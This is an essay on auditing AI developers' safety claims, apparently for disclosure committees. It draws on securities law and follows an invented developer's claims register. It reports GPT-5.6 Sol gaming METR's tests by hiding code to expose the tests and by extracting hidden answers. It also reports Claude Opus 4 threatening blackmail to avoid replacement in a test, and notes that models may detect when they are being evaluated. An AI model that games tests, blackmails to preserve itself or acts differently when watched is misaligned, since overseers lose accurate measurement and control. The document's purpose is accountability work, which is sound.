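The scoring rule can greatly change a measured result, even though measured results look like the easiest claims to verify. In June 2026, METR (2026) published a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the time horizon does not show how long the model can run. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used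 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

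| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given in the summary |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

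Suppose a developer wanted to report this test in a single headline. It could write any of the following, none of which is OpenAI's own wording:

1. "GPT-5.6 Sol completes software tasks that would take a person more than 270 hours."
2. "Outside testers estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours."
3. "METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the model often cheated. Its estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success."

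The 270-hour headline is misleading in any document because it credits the model with work it avoided doing and relies on a figure far longer than the longest tasks in the test.

The 11.3-hour headline is harder to judge, because METR calculated that figure using its standard rule. Transformer notes that it puts the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In a system card, that comparison would reassure readers that the new model is no more capable than one already in use. But the true value could be much higher, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. The headline also omits the cheating, which is itself a safety finding. I would therefore treat it as a half-truth, even though the number is correct.

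The developer has an incentive to report a low figure in a safety assessment and a high one in a sales presentation, so the register should give the scoring rule for each number and list every place where the company uses it.

The third headline would not mislead if the text beside it gives the intervals, the definition of cheating and METR's view that no figure is robust. The text should also mention that OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR's earlier report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful example of how to present results that are uncertain but usable. It gave the range first, 75 to 350 minutes, and then the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, so readers learn how uncertain the result is before they see the estimate.

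METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A register that cited the time horizon as the main evidence for the conclusion would be wrong, even if the conclusion was right.

### Promises too vague to check

A claim to comply with a safety framework can be only as precise as the framework itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not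 mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others reviewed all of it.

The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic had the highest at 34 percent and Cohere the lowest at 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. Companies could therefore make their frameworks much stronger by adopting one another's provisions, but even the best current provisions combined fall well short of the benchmark.

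These scores reflect omissions as well as vagueness. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, the scoring involves judgement, and a company may do more in private than it promises in public. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that the researchers scored.

The findings about wording are better evidence that an officer could not certify many of these promises. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. Most used discretionary language about when they would pause development. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly in terms of AI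 research running at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. A later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which gives the company more room to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

Some thresholds also depend on other companies' models. Meta's applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, so a competitor's release could change whether a finding is true even if Meta's model stays the same. The register should date such claims and name the competing models the company considered.

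Some promises are more specific. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, and an auditor could compare those procedures with meeting records. For each promise, a reviewer can ask what record would show that the company had broken it. If no such record could exist, the register should list the promise as a statement of intention, and the company should not claim to have complied with it.

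### Materiality and opinions in securities law

A system card can contain hundreds of claims, and a company cannot check all of them with equal care. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court established securities law's test for which facts matter most. National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC's voting shares and placed five of its nominees on TSC's board. The two companies then asked shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder sued, claiming that the document sent to voters left out facts about National's control over TSC and about whether the terms were good.

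An appeals court had ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court found this test too loose and required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The fact must have carried real weight in the decision, even if it would not have changed the vote. The Court worried that under the looser test, managers afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". System cards pose the same risk, since a long list of harmless results can make a worrying one hard to find.

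The importance of an event that may never happen also depends on how likely it is. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988), a company had falsely denied in public that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold after the first denial argued that the denials had kept the price down, according to NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*. The Court held that the importance of the talks depended on the probability of the merger and its magnitude for the company. An unlikely merger can therefore be material if it would transform the company, while a purchase of office furniture is immaterial even if it is nearly certain.

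The U.S. Supreme Court returned to uncertain evidence in 2011 in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, and had received reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* explains that Matrixx argued the reports could not be material unless they were statistically significant. The Court rejected that fixed rule and asked whether the information would have significantly changed the "total mix" available to a reasonable investor. A few reports are not automatically material, but their source and content can make them so. By the same reasoning, a developer could not dismiss a worrying result just because its testers obtained it only a few times.

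The Supreme Court set a separate standard for opinions in 2015, in a case against Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes. In the registration statement it filed to sell shares to the public, Omnicare said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For instance, investors would expect a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful to have consulted a lawyer.

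By this reasoning, a system card that says "we believe the model is safe to release" could mislead if the company had tested only an earlier version of the model. But the company would not have to report every disagreement. The Court said that an opinion would not normally be misleading just because it left out one junior lawyer's doubts about a practice that six senior colleagues had approved.

Putting "we believe" before every threshold finding is harmless, and often more honest, if the text gives the basis for the belief. METR did this when it said that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol reached the "Critical" threshold and explained what that view was based on. If a developer leaves out the basis, the phrase protects the company without giving readers any more information.

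### Whose decision, and how to weigh a catastrophe

TSC's shareholders were all deciding how to vote, but the readers of a system card make many different decisions. A business customer decides whether to give its staff access to the model, an investor whether to buy shares, and a government official whether to ask the developer for more information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds outside auditors, board members and the developer's own safety staff to the audience. Members of the public may bear the risk without having any decision to make.

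No single "reasonable reader" can represent everyone who relies on the claims, so the register should name the reader who relies on each claim and the decision that depends on it. I would word each claim for a careful reader without specialist knowledge, such as a customer's risk manager. A risk manager would not suspect, as a specialist would, that a time horizon depends on how the tester scored cheating, and the company can't know which of them will read the page.

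Weighing probability against magnitude works badly for catastrophic harm. Suppose a flaw in a safeguard could cause $10 billion in damage, and nobody can say whether the chance is one in a million or one in a thousand. The expected loss is then between $10,000 and $10 million, and neither figure would matter much to investors in a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the passage the Court adopted in Basic, which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces, the magnitude is weighed "in light of the totality of the company activity", so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it affects the company.

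Counting everyone's losses equally would correct that, but if the possible harm is large enough, almost any chance of it would make a claim material. The whole system card would then be material, producing the avalanche of information that the Court wanted to avoid.

A developer can decide whether a claim is material without knowing the probability of harm. However unlikely the harm, a claim is material if the framework would have required the company to delay the release, restrict access or add safeguards had the claim been false. The company decided how seriously to take the danger when it wrote the framework, so the person filling in the register does not have to judge that again.

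Under this test, a developer whose framework never requires anything definite would find that none of its safety claims are material. Developers should therefore also apply the Supreme Court's test for each of the main readers, and treat a claim as material if it meets either test. Both tests require judgment, so the register should explain each decision in a sentence.

### An invented release and its register

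The later sections follow an invented company, Larkfield, as it releases a model called Wren 3. Larkfield is listed on a US stock exchange and is a large frontier developer under California law. Its staff have split the draft system card into 120 claims and found 18 of them material.

| Type | Claims | Material | Material examples |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Measured result | 58 | 4 | Biological and cyberattack test scores |
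| Threshold finding | 5 | 5 | All five findings that Wren 3 is below a danger threshold |
| Adequacy of a safeguard | 14 | 4 | Filters block most requests for help with weapons |
| Compliance with the framework | 10 | 3 | Larkfield completed its required tests before release |
| Promise about the future | 12 | 1 | Larkfield will retest before it gives the model new tools |
| Opinion | 21 | 1 | The benefits of release outweigh the catastrophic risks |
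| **Total** | **120** | **18** | |

All five threshold findings are material because Larkfield's framework would require stronger safeguards if any of them were false. Most of the measured results are general benchmark scores, which don't affect safety decisions and which customers can easily compare for themselves. The other 102 claims stay in the register but get a simpler check, because the FRONTIER Act would ban knowing inaccuracies in transparency reports even when they are not material.

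The format of Larkfield's register draws on a proposal for scientific publishing. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require an inventory of safety claims with every relevant paper. For each claim, authors would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, and with which tools and safeguards, as well as what remains uncertain and who can examine the evidence. The evidence would be public by default, but dangerous material could go to a confidential panel. If even the panel could not see the evidence, the paper could mention the claim as context but could not use it to show that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate.

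The proposal covers conference papers, but system cards are not peer reviewed, and Larkfield's own reviewers can see material that it could never show to a panel. The strict rule about secret evidence therefore does not carry over to an internal register, though it is still useful for wording the card. If no outsider can examine the evidence for a threshold finding, the card should say so beside the finding.

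The paper includes a sample inventory of claims for a fictional model. One entry states that safety training "reduces" the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests from 71 to 94 percent, which is an increase. Someone skimming the inventory could easily miss this error, but someone checking each claim against its evidence would probably catch it.

In Larkfield's register, the example sentence takes up lines 41 to 43. Line 42 covers the threshold finding:

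| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Wren 3 does not reach the biological threshold in our safety framework." |
| Type | Threshold finding |
| What Larkfield tested | The version intended for release, with safeguards switched off and no internet search |
| Evidence | Test record B-12: 41 percent on 200 laboratory-planning tasks (95 percent interval 34 to 48) |
| Decision rule | Before testing, Larkfield decided that a score of 60 percent or more would count as reaching the threshold |
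| Contrary evidence | Test record B-14: 56 percent on the same tasks with internet search (95 percent interval 49 to 63) |
| What would make it false | Wren 3 can give novices the help that the threshold describes, whether or not the tests detect it |
| Who relies on it | Government officials deciding whether to ask questions, and customers deciding whether to give staff access |
| Material | Yes. If it is false, the framework requires stronger safeguards before release |
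| Who can see the evidence | Outside evaluators under a confidentiality agreement; the public sees a summary |
| Responsible person | Head of biological testing |
| Status | Open, because the wording does not reflect record B-14 |

The fields for the decision rule and for who can see the evidence resemble those in Samadi's template. Samadi also recommends rating documentation quality separately from confidence in the evidence, because a neatly completed entry can describe a weak test.

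A different team ran the B-14 test after the drafter had written the sentence. Both scores are below 60 percent, so a literal reading of the rule would allow the sentence. But customers will use Wren 3 with internet search, and the upper end of the B-14 interval is above the pass mark. A more accurate version would be "Wren 3 scored below our pass mark for the biological threshold, but with internet search the margin was too small to rule out that the model reaches the threshold." Larkfield's framework has no rule for a result that is below the mark but has an interval extending above it.

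## Running a disclosure committee before a model release

Line 42 of Larkfield's register, which covers the sentence about the biological threshold, is still open, and the launch date is near. One test supports the sentence and another comes close to contradicting it. Neither the testers nor the marketing team should settle the wording alone. Listed companies assign such decisions about their SEC filings to a disclosure committee, a group of managers who review the company's statements and the evidence for them before publication.

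### How listed companies run one

A Society for Corporate Governance (2024) survey of its members found that nearly every US public company has a formal disclosure committee, and that about two-thirds of the committees have a written charter. *Unlocking the potential of disclosure committees* (2014), by Financial Executives Research Foundation and EY, is the fullest account of how the committees work. It draws on a survey of 106 companies and interviews with more than a dozen practitioners. The respondents were EY clients and members of a finance executives' association, and more than half had revenue above $2 billion, so the figures probably make the average company look better than it is.

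A charter lists the members, their duties and the executives they report to. Accountants and lawyers are the most common members. In the 2014 survey, the controller or chief accounting officer sat on 90 percent of committees, the general counsel on 72 percent, the head of investor relations on 65 percent and the head of internal audit on 48 percent. Heads of business units were members less often, though many committees invite them to particular meetings.

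One pharmaceutical company in the study prepared its reports in three rounds. A working group wrote the first draft. The disclosure committee discussed the draft and anything else in the company relevant to it, then called its outside lawyers. Finally, the chief executive and the chief financial officer reviewed the updated version with a senior group before it went to the audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the accounts.

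The committees met at least four times a year, usually for an hour, and 88 percent met after the quarter had ended. Only 25 percent reviewed current reports. A model release is more like a current report than a quarterly one because it comes at an irregular date and in a hurry, so a developer that copied the usual quarterly schedule would miss the release.

Fifty-eight percent of the companies kept minutes, 29 percent treated their signed certifications as the record, and 12 percent rarely prepared any formal account. An AI developer needs better records than that, because California's law may require it to show that a false statement was reasonable when made.

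Sub-certifications are signed statements from lower-level managers that senior officers rely on when signing their own certificates. EY's *Corporate governance in focus*, which surveyed 102 companies in late 2025, reports that they have become standard practice. Many companies collect them every quarter from many employees. Some send everyone the same questionnaire, while others tailor the questions to each person's role. At an industrial manufacturer in the 2014 study, the head of each business unit had to report any change since the previous quarter to the two top officers before those officers signed.

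When the SEC recommended disclosure committees in 2002, it expected them to report to senior management, including both certifying officers. In practice, 60 percent of committees reported to the chief financial officer and 45 percent to the chief executive, including almost 30 percent that reported to both. Several of the practitioners favoured reporting to both, because a chief financial officer who alone hears from the committee can filter what the chief executive hears. At 43 percent of the companies, the disclosure committee had no formal contact with the audit committee.

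A company can have a disclosure committee that does little. Brinkley Dickerson, a securities lawyer, told the researchers that he used to ask seminar audiences whether their companies had one, and most people raised a hand. Few kept their hands up when he asked whether it met consistently, worked from a list of issues, heard from top managers and tracked its work. He considered an idle committee a liability, because executives rely on work that nobody is doing. Perkins Coie's *The Hard Truth About Disclosure Committees* (2021) says that at most companies one lawyer and a few finance staff decide what goes into the filings, and that hardly anyone else volunteers information because doing so means extra work.

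### Two cases about news that stopped on the way up

First American, which sells title insurance for property purchases, is an example of the harm this reluctance can cause. It sent customers links to documents through an application called EaglePro. A defect dating from 2014 let anyone with a link open other people's documents by changing the digits in the address. According to the SEC (2021), the defect exposed more than 800 million images, some with social security numbers.

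Staff found the problem in a security test that ended in January 2019 and rated it a medium risk. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Charges Issuer for Inadequate Cybersecurity Disclosure Controls* (2021), someone then entered it in the tracking system as low risk, apparently through a clerical error, which gave the company 90 days to fix it instead of 45. The company missed the longer deadline too.

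On May 24, 2019, a journalist told First American about the flaw. The company issued a statement that evening and filed a current report with the SEC four days later, attaching a press release that mentioned "no preliminary indication of large-scale unauthorized access" to customer information. The executives who approved these statements did not know that staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it. The chief information security officer and the chief information officer learned of the January report shortly after the journalist's call, but did not mention it at any of the numerous meetings they attended with those executives over the next four days.

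First American paid $487,616 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC charged it only with failing to maintain disclosure controls, so the case didn't depend on whether the press release was false. The main lesson for a committee is that having the right people in the meeting was not enough. Nobody appears to have asked them "Did anyone here know about this before today?", and they had no duty to volunteer the answer. A committee needs to put that question to named people in writing every time.

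In the SolarWinds case, a judge later held that mistakes in using an escalation system did not make the system inadequate. That is compatible with the First American outcome, because SolarWinds had a system, while the SEC found that First American had no disclosure controls for cybersecurity. A developer with no route from its test teams to the people who approve system cards would look more like First American.

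The SEC has applied the duty to maintain disclosure controls to information about workplace complaints. Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, had warned investors that it might struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. The SEC found that the company had no controls for collecting complaints of workplace misconduct and bringing them to the people who prepared its disclosures. Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle that charge and a separate one about the terms of its separation agreements, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023).

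SEC commissioner Hester Peirce dissented. In *The SEC Levels Up*, Peirce (2023) argued that the rule covers information a company must disclose, and that the majority had stretched it to cover anything relevant to deciding what to disclose. The SEC did not claim that the warning about staff was misleading. If complaints must go to the disclosure committee because they might affect retention, she wrote, so must changes in workplace amenities and countless other facts. Companies would then spend money tracking whatever interests the SEC at the time, which might distract them from information that investors need.

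Her textual argument is strong, and because both companies settled, no court examined the SEC's reading. But a committee can't decide whether a fact matters before seeing it, so controls have to catch some information that turns out to be unimportant. The practical problem is deciding how much to collect. On the SEC's reasoning, a developer that lists harm by its models as a business risk might have to collect every user complaint.

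A claims register offers a workable limit on what staff escalate. They report any result that is evidence against a material claim, and anything that suggests a risk a filing describes as possible has already occurred. Other complaints and bugs go through the ordinary channels. This is narrower than the *Activision* order, but it would have covered record B-14.

### What the laboratories already have

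Three of the largest developers have people who review a model before release. At OpenAI, this is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group reviews reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

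Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for ensuring that the company follows its safety framework. Under the 2025 versions, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release, and staff could report breaches to the officer anonymously. Anthropic rebuilt the framework around risk reports in 2026.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names several internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that can review the company's response when a model nears a danger threshold. If a model has reached a threshold, the appropriate body must find its safety case adequate before the company releases it generally. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. All three companies revise these documents often, so anyone setting up a committee should work from the current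 versions.

These bodies advise or decide on safeguards and release. The 2025 frameworks do not assign them a line-by-line check of the system card against the test records. Their decisions do make some statements true. If OpenAI's leadership adopts the group's view that a model is below a threshold, the sentence "we determined that the model does not reach the threshold" is accurate, even if the determination was a mistake. But no such decision covers the launch post or most of the system card, including the refusal rates, the captions and the descriptions of how the company ran its tests.

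Anthropic's risk reports come closest to combining the two tasks, because the company publishes a redacted assessment that also informs its own decisions. That is a good reason to use the same evidence for both, but the same people shouldn't approve both, since those who have just approved a release will want the card to support their decision.

### A committee for Wren 3

Larkfield could give a disclosure committee five voting members:

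| Member | What this person can check |
|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | Which tests the company ran, on which version, and which results contradict the draft |
| Security lead | Whether the safeguards run as described, and which details would help an attacker |
| Safety lead | What the framework requires, and whether staff did it |
| Securities lawyer | What the company has already told investors and regulators |
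| Controller, from outside the product line | Whether the records would satisfy someone with no stake in the launch |

The head of product attends to answer questions but doesn't vote. The head of communications brings every launch post and sales document that contains a safety claim. Daily Journal's *Disclosure committees a key component of good disclosure* recommends a mix of finance, legal, risk, investor relations and business-unit members. Larkfield replaces some of these members with people who understand the tests. It leaves internal audit off the committee because audit staff may later have to test the committee's work, although many listed companies do include internal audit.

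The charter should let any one of the five members hold a sentence back from publication. The company can lift the hold by producing the evidence or changing the sentence. The chief executive can also lift it by written decision, which the chair must then report to the board committee that oversees safety. The disclosure committee has no authority to judge whether Wren 3 is safe enough to release.

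A hold on the card can delay the launch. If the card serves as Larkfield's transparency report under California law, Larkfield cannot release the model without it. The committee's power is still limited to reviewing wording, because Larkfield can always end the delay by publishing something accurate. If the accurate wording makes the release look premature, the people who decide on release have the hard decision of whether to go ahead.

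Line 42 is one of them. If the committee adopts the more accurate wording, which describes the result as borderline, it has to refer the matter to Larkfield's release body, because the framework has no rule for borderline results. That body could apply the stronger safeguards, release Wren 3 without internet search, or order more testing. With 200 tasks, the interval extends about 7 points on either side of the score. If the score stayed at 56 percent, Larkfield would need roughly 600 tasks to bring the upper end of the interval below 60.

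Anthropic had a similarly close result in May 2025, when Claude Opus 4 made participants 2.5 times as successful on a test of planning tasks related to biological weapons. That was just below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards, but Anthropic applied them anyway, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

Most of the committee's work has to happen before the final week. A calendar for Wren 3 might look like this:

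| Working days before release | Step |
|---:|---|
| 15 | The evaluation lead freezes the model version, and each claim's owner attaches the records to the register |
| 10 | A working group circulates a draft card in which every claim carries its register number |
| 6 | The committee meets on the 18 material claims and on all contrary evidence |
| 4 | Lawyers and security staff edit the card, and the claim owners see every deletion |
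| 2 | Claim owners sign their sub-certifications, and the chair takes unresolved points to the chief executive |
| 0 | Owners confirm in writing that nothing has changed, and the chair releases the card |

If engineers retrain or adjust the model after day 15, the evaluation lead has to say which results still apply. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that lacked the final safeguards, according to Quartz's *Anthropic's AI model could resort to blackmail*. Findings about a snapshot are worth publishing, but a reader needs to know that the released model differs from it.

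For each material claim, the evidence file contains the records that the register cites, proof of when the company set the pass mark, and every draft of the claim's wording with the reason for each change. The minutes record the committee's questions and the answers it received. An auditor or regulator should be able to reconstruct the decision from the file without interviewing anyone.

Larkfield's sub-certifications should refer to particular claims, because a manager can sign a general statement that "the card is accurate to my knowledge" without reading much of it. The head of biological testing might sign this:

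> I am responsible for lines 41 and 42. I have read both sentences as they will appear. The scores match records B-12 and B-14, and both tests used the version we are releasing. I know of no other result, finished or unfinished, that would lead a careful reader to doubt either sentence.

Because another team ran test B-14, its lead signs as well. The word "unfinished" is included because a worrying test still running on launch day would otherwise go unmentioned. Neither signature should cover the judgement that Wren 3 is below the threshold, which belongs to the senior people who made it. Otherwise the company could push responsibility for its hardest decision onto a technical manager. A lawyer in the 2014 study similarly warned that chief executives should not hide behind other people's certificates and should get the facts themselves.

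The minutes should also record who disagreed, about which line, on what evidence, and how the committee replied. Most dissents need not appear in the system card. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare*, a company can state an opinion without reporting every internal doubt. But if the person who ran the main test behind a sentence thinks the sentence is wrong, readers would want to know, and the card should explain the grounds for the disagreement without naming the person.

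### Reconciling a prospectus with the system cards

A listed developer's committee also has to compare what the company tells investors with what it tells everyone else. Anthropic, for example, submitted a confidential draft of its October 2026 prospectus on June 1 (Anthropic, 2026) and released new models, including Claude Opus 5.5, before it filed publicly. Each release could have made a sentence in the draft out of date.

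The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing runs to about 69,800 words, or 30 percent of the filing (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Warnings help a company if investors later sue, so lawyers write this section broadly. A system card partly serves to justify a release, so its writers have the opposite incentive. The two documents can differ in tone without either being false, but they should not disagree on facts.

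Anthropic's disclosures about blackmail are the clearest case for a committee. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company's prospectus warned that future models could show self-preserving behaviour, including "behaviour resembling blackmail", but did not claim that Claude behaves this way now. Yet in May 2025 Anthropic had published a test in which Claude Opus 4 learned from fictional emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him in 84 percent of runs.

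Securities lawyers would notice the word "could" because in 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet for warning that privacy failures might happen. The shareholders alleged that Alphabet already knew of a bug that had exposed users' data. A blackmail attempt in an invented scenario is a much weaker basis for such a claim than a real leak, and Anthropic designed the test to leave the model almost no other option. Still, the committee would have to check whether the prospectus mentions the test and whether the current models behave the same way. If they do, a better sentence would begin "In tests, our models have" and explain how artificial the tests were.

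The overall ratings are harder to compare. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was not "a major new risk" and that the model's tendency to misbehave was comparable to that of earlier models. In the prospectus, it acknowledged "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These statements are compatible because the card compares one model with its predecessors, while the prospectus covers everything the company might build. But a long series of releases, each slightly riskier than the one before, could add up to a large increase in risk that no single card reports. The committee should therefore ask for the total risk as well as the change from earlier models, and Anthropic's risk reports are the natural place to find that total.

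Another discrepancy concerns testing. In a September draft of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that models may notice when they are being evaluated and called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. That limitation applies to any finding that a model is below a threshold based on its good behavior in a test. A committee would check that each such finding in the current cards includes the same caveat and whatever the testers know about how often the model noticed it was being tested.

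The committee should make a similar comparison for safeguards. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that its filters and monitoring could be circumvented, become outdated or be switched off by accident, and that its customer verification varies by access channel. If a card reports how well the filters block dangerous requests, the committee should ask whether the figure holds for every channel or only for the best-protected one.

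The same draft contained the measured claim that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week in July. Before anyone repeated the figure in a launch post, the committee would want to know whether that week was typical and what counted as safety work.

Readers disagree about whether the prospectus is too alarming or too calm. Anthropic's risk section was 93 pages long, compared with 38 for SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played the danger down and treated the problem of controlling its models as routine. Chakravorti, a business school dean who maintains a register of AI harms, objects that the filing covers harm to others only where it might cost Anthropic money. A committee cannot settle a dispute about tone,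 but it can make sure that the filing includes any fact that would change an investor's decision and that the card includes any fact that would change a customer's.

Each release should prompt a review of the risk section in the latest filing, and each quarterly report should prompt a review of every card published since the previous report.

### Where committees fail, and what helps

In 2025, three AI developers released models without a model card or system card available on release day. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August. Since January 2026, a late card can break California law, and whether a model counts as frontier depends on the statute's definition.

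However, a company facing a legal deadline may publish a card with too little detail, or leave in claims that nobody has had time to check. The freeze on day 15 helps, as does a rule that the company removes any claim still unsupported on day 2 unless the law requires it. If the law does require the claim, the company keeps it and states plainly what it does not know.

The committee will sometimes delay a release, and product leaders will object because weeks matter in this market. The calendar above is optimistic for a company that changes its models until the night before release. The committee can limit delays by spending its meeting on the 18 material claims. If a release still slips because staff could not find the evidence for a material claim, the delay has kept the company from publishing a claim it could not support.

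Legal editing is a subtler danger. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and a lawyer worried about that will want to cut caveats and bad results. Some cuts are proper. California lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redaction and keep the full version for five years. Larkfield's lawyers should have to give one of those reasons for each deletion that changes what a reader would conclude, and the claim's owner should be able to challenge it. The risk that a sentence could hurt the company in court is a reason to check it again, but doesn't justify leaving out a true result that changes its meaning.

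Lawyers may also resist the minutes, since a written dissent is useful to a plaintiff. Their concern is valid, and some staff will be more guarded if they expect a court to read their words. But testers already put their doubts in emails and chat messages, which a court can also obtain. Minutes add a record that the committee heard the doubts and why it went ahead, which leaves the company worse off only if its explanation was poor.

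If every member of a disclosure committee reports to the head of product, even honest members may hesitate to delay a launch on which their manager's bonus depends. Procedure cannot fix this, but Larkfield can reduce the problem by choosing members from different reporting lines, having the general counsel or the board appoint them and set their pay, and giving each of them direct access to the chief executive and the board committee.

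The value of that access depends on the board's independence. The White House accord calls for a board committee, but its members may depend on the executives they oversee. At Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz, a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, although a separate trust elects most of the directors. The founders may therefore have the final say on some questions in a dispute that an employee there takes to the top. A charter should state which board members hear an appeal and exclude anyone who took part in the release decision.

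## Testing the controls at set intervals

Larkfield's disclosure committee now has a charter, a calendar and a set of signed sub-certifications. Someone has to test these procedures to find out whether staff follow them and whether they would catch a false claim. Listed companies have tested their financial controls for two decades.

### The COSO framework

Managers who assess financial controls must measure them against a recognised framework. Most US companies use *Internal Control – Integrated Framework*, published in 1992 and revised in 2013 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a group of five accounting and auditing associations. The framework divides internal control into five components, which the 2013 version breaks down into 17 principles. Managers can call the system effective only if all five components are in place and work together.

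| COSO component | What it would mean for Larkfield's safety claims |
|---|---|
| Control environment | Senior managers back the committee when it holds up a launch |
| Risk assessment | Staff know which claims could be false, and how |
| Control activities | Claim owners check each sentence against the test records |
| Information and communication | A worrying result reaches the people who approve the wording |
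| Monitoring | Someone tests the other four and reports what fails |

Since 2013 the framework has covered non-financial reports as well as financial ones, so a developer can apply it to system cards with little adaptation. It does not help a developer judge whether 200 laboratory-planning tasks are a good measure of biological danger.

### Following one claim through the controls

A control evaluation starts with a specific way a published claim could be false. "The card may be inaccurate" is too vague to test. For line 42 of Larkfield's register, on the biological threshold, a testable version is "one team gets a result that contradicts the finding, and the people approving the sentence never see it."

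Next, the tester names the control that should prevent this. At Larkfield, the evaluation lead searches for contrary results before each release and enters them in the register.

The tester then asks whether the control would work if staff carried it out perfectly. The usual method is a walkthrough, in which the tester follows one claim from the raw test output to the published sentence and asks each person along the way to show what they did. Suppose the walkthrough for line 42 shows that the evaluation lead searches only the biology team's records. Record B-14, the test with internet search, came from another team and reached the register only because that team's lead happened to see the draft. The evaluation lead followed the procedure and would still have missed the record, so the control's design is faulty.

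If the design is sound, the tester checks whether staff carried out the control every time. Larkfield's claim owners must compare each evidence record with the sentence it supports and confirm in writing that the test used the version Larkfield is releasing. In the half-year that includes the Wren 3 launch, the company's registers cite 300 evidence records for Wren 3 and smaller updates. Each record should have a dated confirmation, and the tester counts an exception for each confirmation that is missing, late or wrong.

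### How many records to check

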